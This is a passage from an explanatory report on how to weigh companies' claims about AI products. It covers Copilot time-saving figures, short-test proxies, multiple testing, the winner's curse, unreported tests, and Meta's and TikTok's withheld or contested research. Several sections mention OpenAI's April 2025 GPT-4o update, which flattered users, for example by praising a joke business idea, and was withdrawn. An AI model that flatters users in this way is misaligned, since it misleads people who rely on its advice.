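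The rise from 67% to 75% may also have occurred because employees who found Copilot useless stopped using it before the tenth week. The long-term users would then be more enthusiastic even if nobody's opinion had changed.

During the review, Microsoft permanently withdrew other claims, including that Copilot users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster. The division therefore never judged those claims, and their withdrawal doesn't show that they were false.

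In the same decision, the division accepted some of Microsoft's internal data. The ads did not mention Copilot's limits on file size. Microsoft's records from a typical work week showed that very few requests failed or came back cut short because of these limits, and the division concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product. This was a fairly direct measure of the limits' effect on use, although the records would miss anyone who already knew about the limits and didn't try to exceed them.

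### Estimates of time saved

A UK government press release made a much larger claim about Copilot. *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* (2025) said that a trial involving more than 30,000 health workers found that Copilot could save an average of 43 minutes per person per day. It quoted the head of Microsoft UK, who called this "a reported 43 minutes". Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) said the results came from participants' own estimates.

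The release also said that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month, which is hard to reconcile with 43 minutes a day. At 20 working days a month, that rate would save about 14 hours per person, so about 28,000 people would reach that total. The release based its cost savings estimate on 100,000 users. If the 400,000 hours refer to the same users, each would save four hours a month, or 12 minutes per working day.

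The underlying evaluation may contain both figures, 43 minutes a day and four hours a month. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, which relies on Private Eye's coverage of a freedom of information request, reports that the first came from 86 case studies that participating organizations had nominated, and that the second appears elsewhere in the document. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* cited the 43 minutes when it announced Copilot for 505,000 staff.

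The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) includes its methods along with its results. Staff with Copilot licenses kept diaries for a week, recording how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators analyzed 300 diaries, about a third of those they had asked for. Seventy-two percent of respondents were satisfied with the tool.

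The evaluators then adjusted the time savings. They counted the time spent on a task as a loss if someone had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours and turned a 1.5-hour saving for generating images into a half-hour loss.

The study also included observed work sessions with 11 employees. Copilot users took longer than non-users on a data analysis task (25 minutes, compared with 20.5), and their work was less accurate. On summarizing reports, Copilot users were much faster (under 13 minutes, compared with over 41) and did better work. With so few people, differences in skill could explain either result. But the data analysis task does show why employees' estimates of time saved need to be checked against measured times.

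The department found no robust evidence that time savings led to higher productivity, but it added that this was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft Copilot Study*, summarized the evaluation's conclusion as "satisfaction rose while productivity did not". This is the opposite of the advertiser's mistake, because it treats an outcome the department barely measured as one that didn't change.

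### Predicting long-term effects from short tests

Companies often want to know what a change will do over many months, but most of their tests are much shorter. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities at a workshop. Typical experiments last from three days to three months. A standard problem is to predict how a change in content ranking will affect the number of daily users over six months, using seven days of clicks, likes and return visits.

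The simplest way to predict a long-term effect is to take the short-term effect on the same metric and, if necessary, multiply it by a conversion factor. Suppose that in a company's past experiments, each extra percentage point of users who returned in the first week was associated with an extra 0.4 points of users returning at six months. If a new feature raises first-week returns by 2 points, the company predicts a six-month gain of 0.8 points. More elaborate methods combine several short-term metrics in a formula called a surrogate index. Both methods assume that the feature affects long-term use only through the short-term metrics, and that the link between them is the same as in past experiments.

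Short tests can work well for launch decisions. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Participants agreed that effects rarely switch between positive and negative. The size of an effect is less stable. When Pinterest tested badges, daily use rose by 7% soon after the experiment began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The early result would have been enough to justify launching the badges, but telling investors that they raised daily use by 7% would have overstated the longer-term gain.

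Short-term effects can reverse over time, especially when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker protections against clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Flattery from a chatbot might follow the same pattern, since people can enjoy it at first and tire of it later, but the GPT-4o test ended too soon to tell.

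A proxy can also fail because a company tries to raise it directly. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that knows use at seven days has predicted use at sixty days, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day use goes up, but people have no new reason to keep using the product.

Some companies have too few long experiments to estimate the link, so they use ordinary records of user activity. Self-selection then becomes a problem again. People with more free time use a service more both this week and six months from now, so the two will be correlated even if getting someone to use it more this week has no lasting effect. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, several methods of this kind gave biased estimates of long-term effects, and some got the direction wrong. Their confidence intervals again leave out this error and are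 often much narrower than those from a real long-term test.

A proxy metric is justified when the company has checked it against long experiments on similar changes. A reader can ask to see those experiments and check whether the proxy correctly predicted the size of the effect as well as its direction. A company may have no good comparable past experiments for an AI assistant, and the workshop's participants listed new products among the cases where the simple method may do poorly. They also acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

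### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Even a well-chosen metric can give a false result if the company chose it because of that result. Suppose a shop's assistant has no effect on anything, and the shop tests 20 independent metrics. Each has a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance by luck, and half of those results will be in the assistant's favor. The chance of at least one significant improvement is

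1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40%. If the shop also looks at five countries separately, it has 100 chances, and the probability rises to 92%. Real metrics overlap, because people who visit more also tend to click more, so the true figure would be lower. But a reader who sees only the winning metric has no way to work it out.

A company that tracks many metrics can limit false findings by choosing one before the test to judge whether the change succeeded. Companies call this metric an overall evaluation criterion. The company can still look for surprises in the other metrics, as long as it says that it found them by searching and confirms them in a new test. Alternatively, it can require stronger evidence for each metric. With 20 metrics, a significance threshold of 0.25% instead of 5% keeps the risk of any false finding to 5% at most.

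Outsiders should ask which metric the company chose in advance and what it found on the others. Amazon has at different times promoted its shopping assistant with figures for completed purchases, incremental sales and spending per order. It may have had something new to announce, or it may have picked whichever figure looked best.

Metrics can agree because they share a cause, so their agreement is not necessarily independent confirmation. In the GPT-4o test, users preferred the new version's answers and came back more often, but flattery could have caused both.

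### Return visits and ratings as evidence of value

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get what they came for. But it also pays attention to whether they return, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

There is a good case for this view. People give up their own time to use a product, many can switch to a competitor, and they know better than an outside reviewer what they wanted from it. Some long experiments also support it. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, users worked harder to refine their searches but gradually came back less often. The number of searches could have made the worse version look better, but the long-term drop in return visits was evidence against it.

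An outsider who dismisses what users say they like may also be wrong about what is good for them. According to Fortune (2026), some users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, saying its successor was colder. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, but they evidently valued it.

The April 2025 update is a hard case for this argument because it did well on both return visits and preferences, yet OpenAI withdrew it four days after the rollout began. A defender could reply that the test was too short and that people would have tired of the flattery. That may be true, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows what the average user thought after a few weeks. The complaints came from its most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

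Longer tests would not solve the whole problem, because users can judge some qualities of an answer and not others. They can tell whether a chatbot is quick, pleasant or easy to follow, but often not whether its medical advice is correct. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who jokingly asked the updated model about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea "has potential". Someone who had asked in earnest might have given that answer a thumbs-up and come back the next day for more help.

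Heavy use can also accompany poor well-being. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* summarizes a joint study with OpenAI in which people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers caution that this is a correlation, and unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. Even if so, a rise in daily use could come partly from people who are doing badly.

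OpenAI has a commercial interest in this measure as well. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Return visits are good evidence that people choose to keep using a product. A company that claims the product is good for them also needs a measure that could fall while visits rise, such as the accuracy of the advice or what users think of the advice months after following it.

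## Allowing for tests the company did not report

A company that tests twenty changes and announces only the best result can lead readers to overestimate that change, even if it describes the test honestly. Checking the groups, dates and metric won't reveal the problem, because nothing is wrong with the test itself. Readers need to know how many other tests the company ran and how they came out.

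### The best of twenty tests

Suppose a shop tries 20 changes to its AI assistant, none of which does anything, and each test has a standard error of one percentage point. Most of the results will fall between −2 and +2 points. If the shop reports only the highest, its average value over many repetitions of the exercise is

∫ x · 20 · φ(x) · Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The best of 20 useless changes will therefore show a gain of about 1.9 points on average. The chance that at least one of them looks significantly positive, which takes a gain of more than 1.96 standard errors, is about 40%, the same as for 20 independent metrics in one test.

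A reader who knows the number of tests can allow for it. If a company tests 20 changes that have no effect, the best result will show a gain of two points or more 37% of the time, so a two-point gain is very weak evidence. The best result will show three points or more only about 3% of the time, so a three-point gain is still some evidence of a real effect. But companies seldom report the number of tests, and it can be very large. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100,000 A/B tests a year at Microsoft alone. If none of those changes had any effect, about 2,500 tests would still show a statistically significant gain.

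### How many wins are false

In practice some ideas do work, so it is useful to know what share of the announced wins are real. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) defines the false positive risk as the share that are not real. This differs from the p-value, though people often confuse the two. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the change does nothing, whereas the false positive risk also depends on how many of the company's ideas work. A p-value of 5% therefore does not mean that a result has a 5% chance of being a fluke.

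Imagine that a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them work. Its tests have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they were designed to find, so it detects 80 of the 100. Of the 900 useless ideas, 2.5% (half of the usual 5%) will show a significant gain by luck, which is 22.5. The share of wins that are false is

22.5 / (22.5 + 80) ≈ 22%.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer apply this formula to success rates that several companies or their staff have published. They warn that the companies may count success differently and that nobody knows the true rates.

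| Source of the tests | Ideas that work | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* reached a similar figure by other methods. It analyzed 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that between 18% and 25% of effects significant at the 5% level were really zero, mainly because about 70% of all the effects were zero.

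A stricter threshold greatly reduces the share of wins that are false. If the company in the example accepted only gains with a p-value below 0.5%, and ran tests large enough to keep 80% power, about 3% of its wins would be false. This is one reason to ask for the p-value rather than accept the word "significant".

The success rate was much higher in *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 318 past website tests that the startup Squoosh AI gathered to see whether its simulated shoppers could predict the results. The new version of the page won 137 tests (43%), the original won 113 (36%), and 68 (21%) were inconclusive. Even if all 318 changes had been useless, luck would have produced only about eight wins for the new version, so false positives should make up no more than about 6% of the 137 wins.

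That may reflect this collection more than websites in general. Squoosh selected the tests from a larger private set, without giving its criteria, and then dropped those that had run for 21 days or less. Nearly four in five had a clear winner, which suggests that either the changes were unusually consequential or Squoosh preferred tests with clear results. But the original page won almost as often as the new one. A company that published only the new page's wins from this set would omit 113 tests in which the change made things worse.

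### How much a win exaggerates

Selection also inflates the size of effects that are real. This is the winner's curse, the tendency of results chosen for being large to overstate the true effect. Suppose a change has a true effect of one standard error and the company reports only significant wins. The test has about a 17% chance of producing one. To count as a win, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, so even the smallest reported win is nearly twice the truth. The average is

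1 + φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)) ≈ 1 + 0.252 / 0.169 ≈ 2.5,

or two and a half times the true effect. In a test with 80% power, the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, and the average win overstates it by only about an eighth. The curse is therefore mostly a problem of small tests, or of large tests looking for tiny effects.

Meta's trial of its ad-writing model found a 6.7% lift in click-through rate, with a standard error of roughly 3%. If the true lift were 3%, trials like this one that found a statistically significant gain would report an average lift of about 7.5%. How we read the 6.7% therefore depends partly on how many similar trials Meta ran. It may have run only one, so this calculation doesn't show that the figure is too high.

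The largest claimed gains tend to come from the smallest tests. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a case study that the website GuessTheTest published in 2021 with a headline reporting a 337% increase in conversions. Three of 82 visitors had converted on one page and 12 of 75 on the other, with a p-value of about 0.01. The test would have needed about 42,000 visitors in each group to have 80% power to detect a 10% lift. The three researchers had worked on tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a gain near that size. After criticism from them and others, GuessTheTest added a note that the test was too small and suggested repeating it.

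*MUSE* (2025), a paper on testing several versions at once, describes earlier work showing that adding up only the significant results overstates a company's overall progress. For example, if a company tests 100 useless changes, each with a standard error of one point, it should expect two or three significant gains averaging 2.3 points each. Adding these together would give a total gain of nearly six points, even though none of the changes had any effect.

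One way to correct for the curse is to pull each result toward what the company's earlier tests found. If the true effects of past changes were roughly bell-shaped around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and a new test gives an estimate x with standard error s, the corrected estimate is

x · τ² / (τ² + s²).

If a shop's assistant raised the purchase rate from 10% to 11%, with a standard error of 0.43 points, the one-point gain shrinks to 0.57 points when τ is half a point and to 0.05 points when τ is a tenth of a point. The smaller value is realistic for routine changes, since Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues say that lifts at large companies are typically under 1%, and 1% of a 10% purchase rate is a tenth of a point.

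An AI assistant is a bigger change than a new button, so a larger τ may suit it better. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two related situations. In one, a company tests new ideas against a version it has already optimized, and most of them will probably have no effect. In the other, a company compares many interventions once to pick the best. An outsider can guess which situation applies, but only the company has the record of past tests, including failures, needed to estimate τ.

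### Repeating claimed wins on millions of users

The best check on a claimed improvement is to repeat the test with far more people. The volunteer project Trustworthy A/B Patterns recruits companies to do this for website changes that people believe are effective, such as rounding the corners of buttons. A 2023 article in the Journal of Consumer Research reported that rounded buttons raised the click-through rate from 7.2% to 11.2%, a 55% increase, in a test with 919 visits.

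Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues tested square against rounded buttons on the website of the SeaWorld Orlando theme park and on two Norwegian shopping sites. Each test had between 1.9 and 2.9 million users. The lifts for rounded buttons were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant. The team calculated that if the true lift were 2%, the original test would have had about a 3% chance of detecting it, and a statistically significant gain would have exaggerated it by a factor of about 28.

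The project has now reported eight tests of four changes, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. The other three changes were to page speed, the field for coupon codes and a "sticky" button that stays on the screen as the customer scrolls. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight estimated effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction, one in the opposite direction, and five were not significant. The team accepts that some of the changes may work better in certain conditions, but thinks it more likely that many of the original tests were too small.

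Some earlier claims drew on far more than a handful of visitors. The project's protocol, by Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025), cites a claimed gain of 3.6% for the sticky button from 14 tests with three million users in total. Pooling many tests reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct the result if contributors left out their failed tests.

This evidence has limits. Even with millions of users, the team could not measure purchases or revenue precisely enough, so it used proxies such as clicks and items added to the cart. It also chose to test rounded corners partly because practitioners already doubted the published result, so these eight tests are not a fair sample of all claimed wins.

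The button tests were not publicly preregistered in the usual sense, because that would have revealed the companies' traffic. Instead, the team fixed the metric and length of each test beforehand and posted the effect size it was looking for. A registry for economics experiments later reviewed these dated documents and accepted the tests. The 2025 protocol also let a participating company end the agreement instead of approving a draft result, so results could still be reported selectively. Under the project's current terms, given in GoodUI's *Share Your A/B Tests & Get Expert Feedback*, the project preregisters the details of each test, and companies must allow publication whether the result is positive or negative.

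### Whether companies chase significance

Experimenters can also adjust an individual test until it produces a significant result, a practice called p-hacking. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) studied 2,101 commercial experiments and found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence (a p-value of 0.10). They estimate that this raised the share of false discoveries in the affected tests from 33% to 40%. Most of the false discoveries would have occurred without p-hacking, because about three-quarters of the tested changes had no effect.

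By contrast, the later study *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* found essentially no evidence of p-hacking in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on a large US testing platform. Its simulations suggest that its methods would have detected even a modest amount. The two studies used different data and methods, so both results could be correct for the firms they covered.

The later study suggests that economic incentives are one reason companies might p-hack less than academics. A shop that fools itself into adopting a useless feature wastes money on it. But the same incentive doesn't discourage a shop from running careful tests, learning from all of them and telling investors about only the three that went well. So evidence that companies test honestly isn't evidence that they report all their tests.

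### Complete records from two government units

Measuring how much selection distorts a body of research requires the unpublished results. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained them for trials of "nudges", small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter that influence behavior without banning options or significantly changing financial incentives. Two US teams, one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities, had kept records of every trial they ran and shared them all. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals.

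The average nudge in the journals raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government records. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges.

In the working paper that preceded the article, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the typical academic nudge had 484 people in the treatment group, compared with about 10,000 for the government teams, and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. Academic papers whose best result was just past the threshold for significance outnumbered those whose best result was just short of it by more than four to one. The government records showed no such jump. They estimate that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten trials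 with no significant result, though that figure is uncertain.

The gap arose because the government trials included unpublished ones, which brought their average down. Only 16 of the 126 government trials had appeared in academic papers, and significant results were overrepresented among those 16 too. Academics' involvement in designing a government trial did not explain the gap. The gap therefore does not show that government staff are more honest than professors.

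This matters when comparing a company's claim with published research. Discounting the company's figure for selection but not the academic average would favor the academics, perhaps by a large margin. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure, though people who worked on nudges professionally guessed 1.95.

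### What a company's silence reveals

Outsiders can rarely get a complete record from a company, but they may learn something from its refusal to provide one. In Milgrom's model (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981), buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to his product.

Suppose the true lift from a shop's assistant could be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10%, all equally likely, and the shop knows the figure and can prove it at no cost. If investors took silence to mean the average, 5%, a shop with 6% or more would publish its result. Investors would then realize that silent shops have 0, 2 or 4%, an average of 2%, so a shop with 4% would publish too. The remaining shops would average 1%, so a shop with 2% would also publish, and only a shop with 0% would have no reason to.

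The argument assumes that the company has a result, that its audience knows this, that the company can easily prove the result but cannot fake it, and that the audience will take silence to mean the worst possible result. It also assumes that the company wants everyone to believe the same thing. A company that wants advertisers to think its influence is large and regulators to think it is small may stay silent whatever it found.

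#### Cost and secrecy

If publishing has a cost, silence is weaker evidence of a poor result. Suppose that publishing costs the shop in the example as much as it would lose if investors thought its lift was 2.5 points lower. Shops with a lift of 6% or more will still publish, but shops with 0, 2 or 4% will not, so investors should infer an average lift of 2% from silence instead of zero.

Releasing raw data carries some real risks. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues cite two in explaining why they withheld the raw data from the button tests. One is that people could be identified. AOL once published search records that it thought were anonymous, but reporters identified people in them, and AOL later paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit. The other is that hourly traffic figures can reveal business secrets to competitors.

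These are good reasons to withhold individual records but much weaker reasons to withhold a summary. The project's 2025 protocol argues that the number of users in a test reveals little about a site's traffic if readers don't know how long the test ran. SeaWorld and the Norwegian company even let the team publish the dates, along with the group sizes, click rates and p-values. A company that announces a lift has already disclosed the most commercially interesting number, so publishing the standard error too would give competitors little extra information.

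#### No test to report

A company may also be silent because it never ran a test. Imagine twelve shops, of which six have tested their assistants and found lifts of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%. The other six have run no test, and their assistants would average 5%. Investors can't tell which shops have tested. Those with 6% or more publish, while those with 0 and 2% keep quiet and blend in with the untested shops. The eight silent shops then average 4%, so silence lowers a reasonable estimate only from 5% to 4%. (The shop with 4% gains nothing either way.)

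It helps to ask whether a company ran a randomized test before asking what it found. The answer distinguishes a company that ran a test but won't give the result from one that has nothing to report. If the company won't say whether it ran a test, that is harder to interpret.

If Amazon has a randomized result for its shopping assistant, the disclosure argument suggests that the result is less impressive than the 60% figure the company advertises. A 2% lift would fit that description and still be worth billions of dollars a year to a company of Amazon's size. A company's silence about a result therefore does not by itself show that the product has no effect.

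#### Whether people draw the inference

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple game in which a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld. Senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

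Receivers were not skeptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback. Investors and journalists often lack such feedback because they hear a company's claim once and may never learn what it left out. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence". A regulator or reporter can do some of this by stating, next to the company's figure, that the company declined their request for the number of tests and the other results.

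## Company control over what gets published

Outsiders usually have to guess why a company has said nothing about an experiment. In a few cases, leaks, lawsuits and joint projects with academics have shown how companies decided whether to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how company interests can shape the public record. A company can keep internal research private, publish only the work that suits it, choose study designs that are unlikely to find harm, fund researchers whose approach it likes, or attach conditions to data access. None of this requires faking a result. Internal documents show that companies have kept research private, but the argument about funding rests mostly on evidence from tobacco, medicine and soft drinks.

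Most of the documented cases concern Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, whose recommendation algorithms choose which posts and videos people see. These algorithms are AI systems but not chatbots, so the cases are not evidence of how chatbots affect people. The cases are relevant because AI developers also control their user data and have similar reasons to be careful about what they release.

### Meta's study of people who stopped using Facebook

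In late 2019, Meta (then called Facebook) designed an experiment code-named Project Mercury. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who carried on as normal. The survey firm Nielsen would help collect survey answers and phone-use records. This account comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The brief quotes Meta staff who thought their design was much better than those of outside studies.

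In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and did not publish the results. The school districts say Meta buried the results, and they quote an employee who worried that if the findings leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

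Meta gives a different reason. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), company spokesman Andy Stone said the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Stone said the design failed to solve this problem, so Meta stopped.

The problem is real, because people know when they have quit Facebook. But it better explains why Meta ended the study than why Meta said nothing about it. Meta could have published the pilot and disclosed its weakness, and Stone himself said that other public studies had found the same effect. Some people inside the company also doubted the explanation. Nick Clegg, then a senior policy executive, asked whether media coverage could account for the whole effect, and a staff researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social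 comparison.

The brief describes the pilot but does not give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so outsiders could not settle the matter from it. Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* that the underlying documents were not public and that Meta opposed unsealing them.

The school districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, the Senate asked the company whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. Meta answered "No", and gave the same answer about anxiety. The answer about anxiety is hard to reconcile with an internal document from 2017 that listed increased anxiety among the known negative effects of social media on teenagers. The pilot is weaker evidence of a lie, because the districts don't say in their description of it that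 any participants were teenagers.

A project that Meta ran jointly with academics did eventually publish an unfavorable result on much the same question in a journal. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports two large randomized experiments from before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first of those weeks. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. An effect of 0.06 is small, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and participants' expectations could explain part of it. The paper took six years to reach print, but its publication shows that Meta has not kept every result of this kind from the public.

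### Other unpublished studies and the case for secrecy

The school districts list further research that they say Meta never disclosed. In 2023, the company began following 4,000 US teenagers over a school year. In early results, 37% reported low "attentiveness" on Instagram, meaning unintended or habitual use, and 28% had trouble controlling their use. In a separate survey of 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries, people who reported low attentiveness said the apps interfered with their lives 20% to 25% more than others did.

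Neither study randomly assigned anyone to use Instagram, so the results could reflect self-selection. But they do show that Meta had relevant data that outside researchers lacked. One employee also objected to the acronym MYST for the teen study because it would make the work "sound more interesting when/if it leaks".

The plaintiffs selected all of this evidence from Meta's files, and Stone called the quotations cherry-picked. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, a federal court refused to dismiss the claims of one district, Breathitt County, before trial. The ruling means that a jury could reasonably find for the district, but it doesn't establish that the allegations are true. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle a lawsuit over social media harms and to introduce a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 (Kovac, 2026, *Meta to pay $18 billion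 and make sweeping app changes*). The settlement doesn't establish why Meta ended Project Mercury.

Companies have an argument for keeping such research private. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that an earlier leak had shown how outsiders could misinterpret and misrepresent internal research. The analyst has a point about incentives, because a company may have to hand its studies of harm to people who are suing it, and it can avoid this by not doing the studies. If outsiders treat every such study as an admission of guilt, companies will probably do fewer of them.

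Some former and current employees say this has already happened. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta employees gave Congress documents and alleged that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using virtual-reality headsets. The employees also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that Facebook had shut down work on detecting harm and that managers expected the team to launch features to increase engagement, such as a prayer-hands reaction to posts. Preventing research is harder to detect than hiding it, because there are no results to leak.

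A company can also try to weaken outside research. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports on documents in which Meta set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to worsening mental health. Seeking such criticism isn't misconduct in itself, and many scholars had their own reasons to criticize Haidt's work. But the same documents show that Meta turned down internal proposals to study teenagers' health.

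### TikTok's holdout and placebo tests

In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content. It kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to test whether the safer feed would reduce "stickiness", or how much people kept using the app. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on a confidential TikTok document about the test.

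The holdout included a 16-year-old whose feed showed him videos about suicide and self-harm, and who died by suicide in February 2022. According to TikTok's document, the company's protections had not taken effect on his account "by design". One case cannot show that the old algorithm caused his death, but comparing serious harms in the holdout with those among all other users might show whether the algorithm raised the risk.

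New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to an existing lawsuit in October 2026. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests keep the original version of the app. The company denied that this makes the app less safe for them and said it tests features, as most companies do, to see how they work in the real world.

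The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok gave non-working safety tools to thousands of people who tried to turn them on, including teenagers and children. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) gives the example of Algo Refresh, a tool that resets recommendations for people who want to escape unwanted or harmful videos. New York says these experiments measured engagement and advertising revenue. *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that TikTok disputes the allegations. The case was still pending in October. In September, TikTok had agreed to pay up to $300 million to settle a similar case in Alabama.

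Both designs make sense as experiments. The dummy button, for instance, separates the effect of resetting the feed from the effect of believing it was reset. Drug trials use placebos for the same reason, but patients in those trials know they may receive one. If New York is right, the children here had asked for protection and thought they had it.

The size of the holdout is harder to defend. With 15 million people on the old version and 135 million on the new one, the standard error of the difference in average use is

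√(1 / 15,000,000 + 1 / 135,000,000) ≈ 0.00027

standard deviations, so the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of less than a thousandth of a standard deviation. With a holdout of 1.5 million, it could still have detected about two thousandths. A larger group would help to measure rare harms, but the reported purpose was to measure engagement.

Claims Journal's account doesn't include the test's results. TikTok presumably knows how much a safer feed reduced use, if at all, and that number would help regulators judge whether safety and revenue conflict.

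### Choosing what to publish and how to measure it

Companies also publish some of their research, and favorable results probably pass internal review more easily. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list papers from Meta reporting that Facebook helps people recover from grief, live longer and turn out to vote. They accept that each finding may be true but argue that the papers together give a one-sided picture, for the same reason that a company's announced wins do. Their conclusion is an inference, since nobody outside the company can compare the published papers with the unpublished ones.

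A paper by Facebook employees on hate groups shows how little an outsider can tell from a company's published research. It reported a substantial fall in hate speech after Facebook banned several important accounts at once. Facebook was responding to a surge in hate speech during the protests of 2020, and the surge was subsiding on other platforms too, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed. They think it more likely that Facebook had already tried other measures than that its first attempt succeeded, which seems reasonable but is still a guess.

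Design choices leave more evidence because readers can see them. When Twitter tested notes written by users to correct misleading posts, its researchers measured engagement with a post after a note appeared and found a meaningful reduction. But most sharing happens early. Suppose people share a false post 9,000 times before the note appears and would share it another 1,000 times afterwards. A note that halves the later sharing reduces the total by only 5%. Twitter's measure would be suitable for judging whether people pay attention to notes, but not whether notes stop misinformation.

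Experiments that ask people to take a break from a platform may miss harms that build up over years and don't disappear within a few weeks. People who quit also still live among people who haven't, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare them to non-smokers in an office full of smokers. A small effect in such a study therefore doesn't rule out a larger one over a lifetime of use. But independent academics also run short experiments, partly because long ones are expensive, so the choice of a short design is not by itself a sign of bad faith.

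### Funding and undisclosed ties

Funding can shift a field even if no researcher changes a conclusion. In a hypothetical field, ten laboratories each run two studies a year. Five use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and five use one that finds it in 20%. Of the 20 studies published each year, 8 (40%) find harm. A company then pays the second group to run six studies per laboratory each year. Now 40 studies are published each year, and 12 (30%) find harm. The literature has become more reassuring, even though every researcher is honest and the money didn't alter how any study was done or what it found.

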